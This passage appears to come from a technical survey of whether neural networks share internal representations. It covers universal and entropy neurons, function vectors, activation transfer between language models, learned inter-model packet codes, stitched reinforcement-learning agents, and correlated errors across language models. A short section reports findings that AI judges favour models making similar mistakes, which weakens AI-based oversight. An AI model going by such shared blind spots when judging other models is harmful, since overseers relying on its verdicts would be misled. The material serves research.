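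For each neuron in one model, they found the most correlated neuron in each of the other four over 100 million tokens, and averaged the four correlations. They then subtracted the average they got after replacing the other models' neurons with random mixtures of neurons. They called a neuron universal if the difference exceeded 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%, though the paper also gives this share as 1.23%. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M.

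Despite these low figures, the models could be performing the same computations, because a computation can be spread over different sets of neurons. Most neurons also correlated best with neurons at a similar depth in the other models, which suggests that the models process information in a partly similar order.

Gurnee and colleagues also examined neurons' output weights, which show how active neurons affect the model's predictions. They found a large family of late neurons that raise the logits of a coherent set of tokens, such as second-person pronouns or single-digit numbers. Other neurons, typically in even later layers, suppress such sets. One, for example, makes every number between 1700 and 2050 less likely, mainly suppressing years. A small third group changes how evenly the model spreads probability over tokens.

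In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed that this third group, the entropy neurons, works like the entropy features that Chen and colleagues moved through a stitch. The neurons lengthen the state in directions that the readout ignores, so the rescaling step shrinks all the logits. GPT-2 small has around a dozen such directions in its 768-dimensional state.

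Suppose the state has length 3 and an entropy neuron adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to it. The new length is 5, so rescaling reduces every logit to three-fifths of its former value. If the top token's logit was 2 higher than that of the only other candidate, the gap shrinks to 1.2. The top token's probability falls from 88% to 77%, but it remains the most likely token.

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured the change in loss, once with the rescaling factor free to vary and once with it held constant. Holding it constant made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons but a large difference for six entropy neurons, and for some of those it removed most of the change in loss.

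"Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models" reports entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma and Llama 2, which come from five developers. When a text repeats itself, these neurons make the model less confident that the repetition will continue, which limits the loss if it doesn't. The paper also describes token frequency neurons, which shift the model's predictions towards or away from each token's overall frequency.

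This is good evidence that the same late-layer mechanism appears across model families, but the mechanism mainly controls confidence. Two models with identical entropy neurons could still rank the options differently. If the models sample their outputs, the neurons affect how often each one produces something other than its top-ranked option, but they hardly affect which option ranks first.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training. Universal neurons appeared early and became more numerous, especially in deeper layers, and over 80% of them were still universal at later checkpoints. Removing them significantly increased the loss and changed the output probabilities. Removing those in the first layer had the largest effects. None of these studies moved a neuron's contribution from one model to another, which would directly test whether two matching neurons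 have the same function.

### Detecting an input and driving an output

A feature can reliably detect something in the text without being useful for steering the model's output. An input feature's activity indicates something about the text, such as the presence of a month's name. An output feature, when strengthened, changes what the model writes in the expected way. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) cites a finding by Arad and colleagues (2025) that the same SAE feature rarely plays both roles.

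Methods for matching features between models usually compare when the features are active, which tests only their input role. The separation of the two roles would help explain why Ognev and colleagues' shared features agreed much better on what activates them than on what they do. To transfer a behaviour, one should first check that the feature drives it in the original model, then measure the feature's effect again in the second model.

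### Function vectors

Nadaf studied a similar separation with function vectors, which are steering vectors for tasks. A vector for producing opposites, for instance, comes from comparing prompts with worked examples ("hot" and "cold", "big" and "small") to prompts without them. Nadaf tested twelve tasks on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

Nadaf tested whether the answer is visible inside the model before it appears in the output. He applied the model's own readout to the unsteered state at each layer and checked whether the right token was among the top ten. In 58 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked and the readout found the answer at some layer. In ten, steering worked but the readout failed at every layer. In only three did the readout find the answer when steering failed.

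Nadaf then trained small neural networks as probes on the ten cases where the readout had failed. As a control, identical probes had to learn randomly shuffled answers. Here are three of the cases:

| Model and task | Reported accuracy with vector | Best readout score | Best probe | Probe with shuffled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base, capital cities | 88% | 6% | 40% | about 13% |
| Llama instruct, first letter of a word | 96% | 5% | 49% | about 31% |
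| Gemma instruct, first letter of a word | 100% | 8% | 91% | 35% |

The probes recovered answers in five of the ten cases, so there the state contained the information in a form that the readout couldn't use. In the other five, no method found it. (A separate table in the paper lists 14 cases instead of ten. The accuracies with the vector also seem to be for favourable prompts, since the average for capital cities over all eight phrasings is 67%.)

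Part of the gap probably comes from the scoring. Nadaf counts a steered answer as correct if it appears anywhere in the first few tokens, but the readout test counts only the answer's first token in the very next position. At the last layer, the readout is the model's own next-token prediction. With the vector added, the readout found the right capital in at most 8% of cases at any layer of Llama's base model. If steering makes the model name the right capital most of the time, the name must usually come after some other token or begin with a different token from the one used in the test.

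The evidence on depth doesn't depend on these cases. Across tasks, vectors generally worked best in early layers, while answers became readable in late layers. For the past tense in Llama's instruction-tuned version, which has 32 layers, the vector worked best at about layer 14 on average, and the answer first appeared in the readout at layer 24. When Nadaf passed the vectors themselves through the readout, they mostly promoted meaningless word fragments rather than answers, even for tasks on which steering was over 90% accurate.

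A function vector therefore seems to specify the task, and the layers after it compute the answer. If so, this computation spans ten or more layers in the middle and later parts of the network, and the readout is only the last step, so comparing two models' readouts would miss most of it. Nadaf didn't try transferring a function vector between models, but doing so would mainly test whether the vector specifies the same task in the second model.

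Even models of similar size may respond differently to such an instruction. In the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, adding the vector for the colours of objects raised the readout's score on later layers from 1% to 92%. In Llama and Gemma, adding the vectors barely raised this score where the readout had failed.

### A state that several later computations share

In *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked whether different late computations read from the same internal state. They gave a model a description, such as a set of relations between people, and recorded its internal state before the question appeared. They then continued the same text in different ways, asking the model to look up a relation, compare two, reverse one or combine several.

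They compressed the state in four ways, including one code for all the questions and a separate code for each. The single code gave the shortest overall description, 1.29 against 1.51 for separate codes in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 1.19 against 1.48 in Llama-3-8B. The codes preserved the models' responses about equally well, so the single code's advantage is its shorter description, which depends partly on how one weighs complexity. When tested on 16 small networks whose design was known, the method identified 14 correctly but classified one with separate codes as having a shared code.

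The interchanges, in which Ma and colleagues moved the shared code from one text to another within the same model, are more direct evidence. The output changed as predicted 91% of the time, and 88% of the facts that should not have changed stayed the same. The combined score was 0.88, compared with 0.78 for codes from a different kind of problem and 0.53 for random codes of similar strength.

The shared state was clearest around layers 16 to 23 of Qwen's 28 and faded near the output, where processing becomes specific to the question. Most of the components that contributed to it were in layers 11 to 18, and most of those that used it were in layers 22 to 26. These experiments didn't transfer the state between models, so they don't show that Qwen and Llama share an interface. They suggest looking for one roughly two-thirds of the way through each model, and for the components that use it in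 the layers just after.

### Moving a question between language models

In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit moved activation states between models. One model processed a question, and a small trained network translated its middle-layer state for a second model, whose only prompt was "Answer:". The translated state replaced the second model's own middle-layer state at the last position of that prompt, and the second model then generated up to 25 tokens.

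The first measure in the table is how often the translated state was closer to the receiver's own state for the right question than to its states for 19 others. The second is the same comparison for the text that the receiver wrote. Guessing would score 5% on both. As a control, the receiver also got the state for a wrong question.

| Sender and receiver | State matches the question | Text matches the question | Text matches after wrong state |
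|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini | 45% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B | 50% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B | 45% | 0% | 3.3% |

The translations looked equally good for all three pairs, but they affected only Phi-3-mini's output. The effect was weak, appearing in 7 of 30 attempts. Each of the ten questions was tried three times, so a few questions could account for all of it. Most of the texts were related to the question but didn't answer it. A question about the square of 9 led to a calculation of a triangle's area, and one about the wheels on a bicycle led to a count of animals' legs. Some information about the topic evidently got across, but too little for the receiver to answer.

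The experiment used only the middle layer, so Mistral might have responded at another depth. Its size, lack of instruction training or compressed weights could also explain why it didn't respond. The token position mattered too. In a pilot, replacing the first token's state, which is unusually large in these models, ruined everything the receiver wrote afterwards.

### Private codes

In *Portable Semantics, Private Dialects*, Marincat (2026) tested models that had learned to communicate through internal states. Each team was a relay of four copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The first copy read a starting number, and the others applied operations to it modulo 17. For example, applying "multiply by 3 and add 4" to 5 gives 19, which becomes 2. The copies could pass on only a "packet" of two vectors. The original Qwen weights stayed frozen, and each team trained a small set of additional weights,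 including those that write and read the packets.

Six teams learned to do this when each copy could see only its own part of the problem. Within a team, packets that carried the same number were almost always interchangeable, so they had a consistent meaning. Marincat then moved packets between teams in all 30 combinations of sender and receiver.

Two teams that started from the same random weights but trained on the problems in a different order could use each other's packets perfectly, and another such pair mostly could. All 26 combinations with different starting weights failed. Without translation, accuracy averaged 4%, about chance. Marincat also fitted translations on nine of the 17 numbers and tested them on the other eight. A rotation reached 36%, an affine map 20% and a small neural network 10%.

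Marincat cautions that this doesn't prove translation impossible. Nine examples are also far too few to determine a rotation among hundreds of dimensions, and 36% is well above chance, so the codes may have more in common than these maps could capture. Still, the result shows that models that share almost all their weights and are trained on the same task can have codes that aren't directly interchangeable.

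Compatibility also varied along the relay. In an analysis added after the main study, Marincat compared two teams with the same starting weights and problems. Each copy in the first team received only its own part of the problem, as before, while each copy in the second received the whole problem with its own part labeled. The table shows how often the answer stayed correct when a packet with the right number came from another run. Guessing would be correct about 6% of the time.

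| Receiving team | Packet from | First handover | Second handover | Third handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted view | Own team | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Restricted view | Full-view team | 7% | 5% | 57% |
| Full view | Own team | 13% | 18% | 49% |
| Full view | Restricted-view team | 4% | 8% | 31% |

Only the last handover worked to any extent between the teams. This is only one pair of teams, and the handovers are steps in a relay rather than layers of a network, so it is too early to conclude that codes generally converge towards the output. The full-view team couldn't reliably use even its own packets from other problems, which suggests that the packets' meaning depended on the particular problem.

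A code of that kind can hinder later learning. Marincat took an earlier full-view team, without the labels, and trained it on a new set of operations. The team reached 6% accuracy with its old packet-handling weights frozen, 17% when those weights could also change, and 86% when fresh random weights replaced them and everything else stayed the same. For two restricted-view teams, keeping the old weights neither helped nor hurt much. Their packets also transmitted numbers perfectly in problems with the new operations, although the teams couldn't carry out those operations without further training.

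## Stitched agents and comparisons of actual choices

Researchers have also stitched together agents that drive a car, land a spacecraft or move a robot arm. These agents output actions, so a badly translated state can end in a crash. The experiments test whether one agent's controller can work with another agent's perception. They rarely test whether the two agents would choose the same actions. The best evidence on that question comes from comparing language models' answers.

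### Encoder and controller

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, and training makes the ones that lead to reward more likely. Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *R3L*, treat such an agent as two parts. The encoder $\phi$ turns an observation $o$, such as a frame of a driving game, into an internal state, and the controller $\psi$ turns that state into an action:

$$a = \psi(\phi(o))$$

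The encoder and controller are trained together as one network, so where to divide them is a choice. *R3L* defines the encoder as the convolutional layers and the controller as everything after them, so the controller contains several layers, not just a readout.

Researchers usually stitch agents together to save training time. Suppose agent A has learned to drive at full speed on a red background and agent B has learned to drive slowly on a green one. An agent that combines A's encoder with B's controller should then drive slowly on a red background, which neither agent has practised.

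### Parts that trained together

The earliest of these experiments made the parts compatible by training them jointly. In *Learning Modular Neural Network Policies for Multi-Task and Multi-Robot Transfer*, Devin, Gupta and colleagues (2016) gave each simulated robot arm its own controller and each task an encoder shared by all the arms. Three arms and four coloured blocks to reach for made 12 combinations. They trained on 11 and assembled a policy for the twelfth from the trained parts.

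The new agent's hand finished 0.08 to 0.28 units from the right block, depending on where the block was. A random network finished more than 1.1 units away, and the same arm with the encoder for another block finished more than 1.6 units away. A similar test with pushing a block also worked. A test with pulling a drawer failed, although the assembled agent then learned the task faster than one starting from scratch.

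Each controller had worked with several encoders during training, which pushed all of them towards a common code. The result therefore shows that training can create interchangeable parts, but it provides no evidence that separately trained agents develop them.

### Robots that trained separately

*Policy Stitching* (Jian, Lee and colleagues, 2023) trained agents separately but represented each agent's internal states by their angles to a shared set of anchors, as in relative representations. In eight simulated combinations of arm and task, the stitched agents succeeded in 2% to 27% of attempts with the anchors and 3% to 15% without them. The anchors clearly helped in the three easier combinations, but in three of the five harder ones the agents did slightly better without them. The paper gives no success rates for the original agents, so how much stitching lowered success is unknown.

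In one combination, the arm touched the object in 99.9% of attempts but finished the task in only 24%. When a real arm had to push a cube to a target, the stitched agent touched the cube every time and succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts. Without anchors, it never succeeded. Some of the failures probably have little to do with translation, because a controller that has only pushed objects hasn't learned to lift them, even if the stitch is perfect.

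Jian, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Stitching*, avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the cameras. Each robot learned from 200 demonstrations and used two cameras, each with its own encoder. Before stitching, every robot succeeded 100% of the time with its own cameras. The researchers then replaced one encoder with another robot's and tested the result in simulation, averaging over seven kinds of camera change:

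| Task | Original robot, new camera | Stitched without anchors | Stitched with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a cube | 71% | 33% | 97% |
| Lift a cube | 46% | 19% | 91% |
| Move a can | 38% | 12% | 76% |
| Stack two cubes | 27% | 7% | 91% |
| Open a door | 27% | 4% | 60% |

On a real robot, success ranged from 100% for reaching a cube to 45% for stacking. Without anchors, it was zero on every task. These results are good, but the set-up was favourable because only part of the controller's input came from a foreign encoder. The controller kept one of its own encoders and received the position of the robot's hand directly.

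### Driving, landing and Pong

Ricciardi and colleagues stitched agents for CarRacing, a game that rewards progress round a track. *R3L* requires every agent to train with anchors from the start. A later method, SAPS, works on ordinary agents that have already finished training (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025, *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*). It collects matching frames from two versions of the game, by recolouring them or by replaying the same actions in both, and fits an affine map between the two encoders' states. This is direct matching, so the reward isn't used to fit the stitch.

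The table compares average scores. The second column gives the score of an ordinary agent trained in the conditions that the stitched agent faces.

| Encoder → controller | Trained for the conditions | No stitch | R3L | SAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green → green, separate training runs | 829 | 175 | 781 | 822 |
| Blue → green | 852 | 137 | 791 | 839 |
| Distant camera → green | 872 | 152 | 527 | 714 |
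| Green → slow driving | 996 | 148 | 268 | 764 |
| Green → scrambled controls | 879 | 106 | 781 | 846 |

A change of colour barely lowered the scores with SAPS. The distant camera and slow driving lowered them more, and the slow-driving scores varied a lot between agents, so the paper's description of SAPS as comparable to full training in every variation is too generous. Stitching explains only part of R3L's drop in score on slow driving, since an agent trained with anchors scored only 624 on that task before any stitching.

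The last row is the most interesting for the question of choice. The game has five actions (left, right, accelerate, brake and do nothing), and the scrambled version reorders them. The controller must therefore output a different number for the same bend, yet it still works with an encoder from an agent that used the normal order. This is close to the earlier example of two networks with matching states and swapped readouts. The encoders' states are interchangeable even though the controllers attach different outputs to them.

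Stitched agents did much worse in games that leave little room for error. In LunarLander, where the agent must land a spacecraft on a platform, ordinary agents scored 221 on a white background and 192 on a red one, while SAPS agents scored between 8 and 52. They scored this low even though the two encoders' states for matching frames had average cosine similarities of at least 0.92 after alignment. Ricciardi and colleagues suspect that a slight mismatch is enough to send the lander off course. When the controller came from an agent trained in weaker gravity, the stitched agents scored below −200, only slightly better than with no stitch.

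In Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, the original agents won by the maximum of 21 points. R3L's stitched agents averaged between −7 and 8. For some combinations, the average was about 0 with a standard deviation of 20, which is only possible if the agents won some games and lost others, nearly all by close to 21 points.

Ricciardi and colleagues point out that a car can correct a poor turn at the next step, whereas mistakes in Pong are harder to recover from. Even a stitched agent that picks the intended action 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without an error, if its errors are independent. Its score depends on both how often it errs and how much harm each error does, so a low score doesn't show that the controller picks the wrong action in most states.

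### Stitched predictions with a shared planner

Some agents plan using a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change after a given action. The planner, a search program, tries many sequences of actions in the model and picks one whose predicted result is close to the goal. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, compared world models built on the image encoders DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE. Each model had a six-layer predictor. They joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another through small trained networks and measured how often the planner reached its goal in two simulated environments.

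| First half → second half | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 alone | 100% | 90% |
| SigLIP alone | 100% | 86% |
| MAE alone | 88% | 56% |
| DINOv2 → SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
| SigLIP → DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
| DINOv2 → MAE | 84% | 42% |
| SigLIP → MAE | 88% | 50% |
| MAE → DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE → SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

Li and colleagues attribute the last two results in Wall mainly to MAE being the weaker model there. But MAE's first half reaches the goal 56% of the time with its own second half, so its states must contain much of what planning needs. The stitch, or the other model's second half, evidently can't make use of it. (The paper's text gives MAE's own success rates as 90% and 66%, slightly higher than its table.)

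The paper's summary measure, the retention score, also makes the stitched models look better than they are. It divides the stitched model's success rate by the product of the two original models' rates. For SigLIP → MAE in Wall, this gives 0.50/(0.86 × 0.56) = 1.04, which looks like full retention, although the stitched model succeeded less often than either original.

Even a perfect result would concern prediction only. The search program selects the action, and it is the same for all the models.

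### Do the controllers choose alike?

*R3L* and SAPS both joined encoders to controllers from other training runs and other tasks. Jian and colleagues also compared the two robots' controllers within a stitched agent and report that the choice of controller made no difference to performance. This is unsurprising, because the two robots seem to have learned from the same recorded movements, replayed in front of different cameras. All these studies measured success or total reward, and none reports how often two controllers pick the same action from the same state.

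Success rate is a poor substitute for that figure. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes robot policies that trained on the same task from different random seeds but behaved quite differently. In a peg-insertion task, some policies learned to turn the peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it again, which worked in simulation but was prone to fail on real hardware. Two policies can therefore have similar success rates in simulation while making different choices throughout.

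The missing experiment would be easy to run. One could feed recorded frames to a single encoder, pass the translated states to two controllers and count how often they choose the same action. This count should be compared with the agreement expected by chance, which can be high when some actions are common. If each controller accelerates on 60% of frames and uses each of the other four actions on 10%, two controllers whose choices were unrelated would still agree on 0.36 + 4 × 0.01 = 40% of frames.

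### Why wrong answers are more telling

Language models' choices are easier to compare, because thousands of models have answered the same multiple-choice questions. Chance agreement matters here too. If models A and B have accuracies $p_A$ and $p_B$ on questions with $n$ options, and their errors are independent and evenly spread, they should agree on a share of

$$p_A p_B + \frac{(1-p_A)(1-p_B)}{n-1}$$

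With four options, this gives:

| Accuracy of each model | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement overall | Agreement when both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36% | 16% | 41.3% | 33.3% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 81.3% | 33.3% |

Two accurate models agree most of the time even if they have nothing else in common, because each question has only one right answer. When both are wrong, there are three wrong options they could have chosen, so the chance rate of agreement is a third however accurate they are.

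Kim and colleagues use this measure in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both erred, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. This rate was higher for models with the same developer or base architecture, and substantially higher for more accurate models. Kim and colleagues take the latter as a sign that models' errors converge as the models improve. Other measures, such as overall agreement, gave similar results.

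The measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also corrects for accuracy but counts agreement on right answers as well. The standard correction subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides by the largest value that difference could have. Two models with 90% accuracy would agree on 81.3% of questions by chance, so if they agreed on 85%, they would score (85 − 81.3)/(100 − 81.3) = 0.20. Two models with 60% accuracy that agree on only 60% of questions would score 0.32, so the second pair is more alike. Goel and colleagues also use the probabilities that models give to each option, which Kim and colleagues recommend when they are available. This matters when two models have almost the same probabilities but different top answers.

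Goel and colleagues are concerned that developers increasingly use one model to judge another. They found that judges favour models that make mistakes similar to their own, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

But the baseline of a third is probably too low. Both measures treat all wrong answers as equally likely, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some are closer to being right and may attract the more accurate models. Suppose that any model that errs on a question picks the most tempting wrong option 70% of the time and the other two 20% and 10%. Two unrelated models would then agree on 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 54% of their joint errors, not far below the 60% observed. Mistakes in the answer key would also raise agreement, since two models that both gave the correct answer would be counted as making the same error. Accurate models make few genuine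 errors, so these mistakes would account for a larger share of the errors counted against them.

### Newcomb-like questions

Questions without an agreed right answer avoid part of this problem. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take both the box and a visible $1,000. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the box only if it expected you to leave the $1,000. As in Lewis's prisoner's dilemma against a replica, evidential decision theory recommends leaving the $1,000 and causal decision theory recommends taking both.

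In *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues (2024) asked models from several developers two kinds of question. Capability questions have a clear right answer, such as what a given theory recommends in a given case. Attitude questions ask what one should do in cases where decision theorists disagree. Attitudes differed considerably between models, but each model was fairly consistent across different types of question. Models that did better on the capability questions tended to favour the evidential answer.

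Large differences in attitude are good evidence that language models in general do not settle such choices alike. The newer tests by Kundu and colleagues support this, since not every model cooperated even with an opponent described as fully similar. Strong models may agree more, given the link with capability, but that link is a correlation across a limited set of models that are now old. A model may also answer a question about a dilemma differently from how it would act as an agent with something at stake.

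### Three explanations for agreement

Suppose two models both answer that Sydney is the capital of Australia. They may have learned the same mistake from the same web pages. They may both lack knowledge of the capital and guess the most famous city. Or both may have some information that the capital is Canberra, but the same computation in their later layers favors the more familiar name. Only the last case involves a shared way of selecting an answer, which could make the models agree on unrelated questions where familiarity and knowledge conflict.

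Higher agreement on wrong answers between models from one developer suggests that they share training data or a base model, though they probably also share more of their computation. High agreement between accurate models from different developers is easier to explain by their ability and by plausible wrong options, but their training data also overlap.

If two models agree on new questions, such as ones about invented cities, they can't have memorised the answers from the same page. But they could still have learned similar habits of guessing from similar text and carry out those habits in different ways. Grant's counting networks gave matching answers by different procedures. Detecting such a difference requires intervening on the models' internal states, and none of the comparisons of language models' answers described here involved this.
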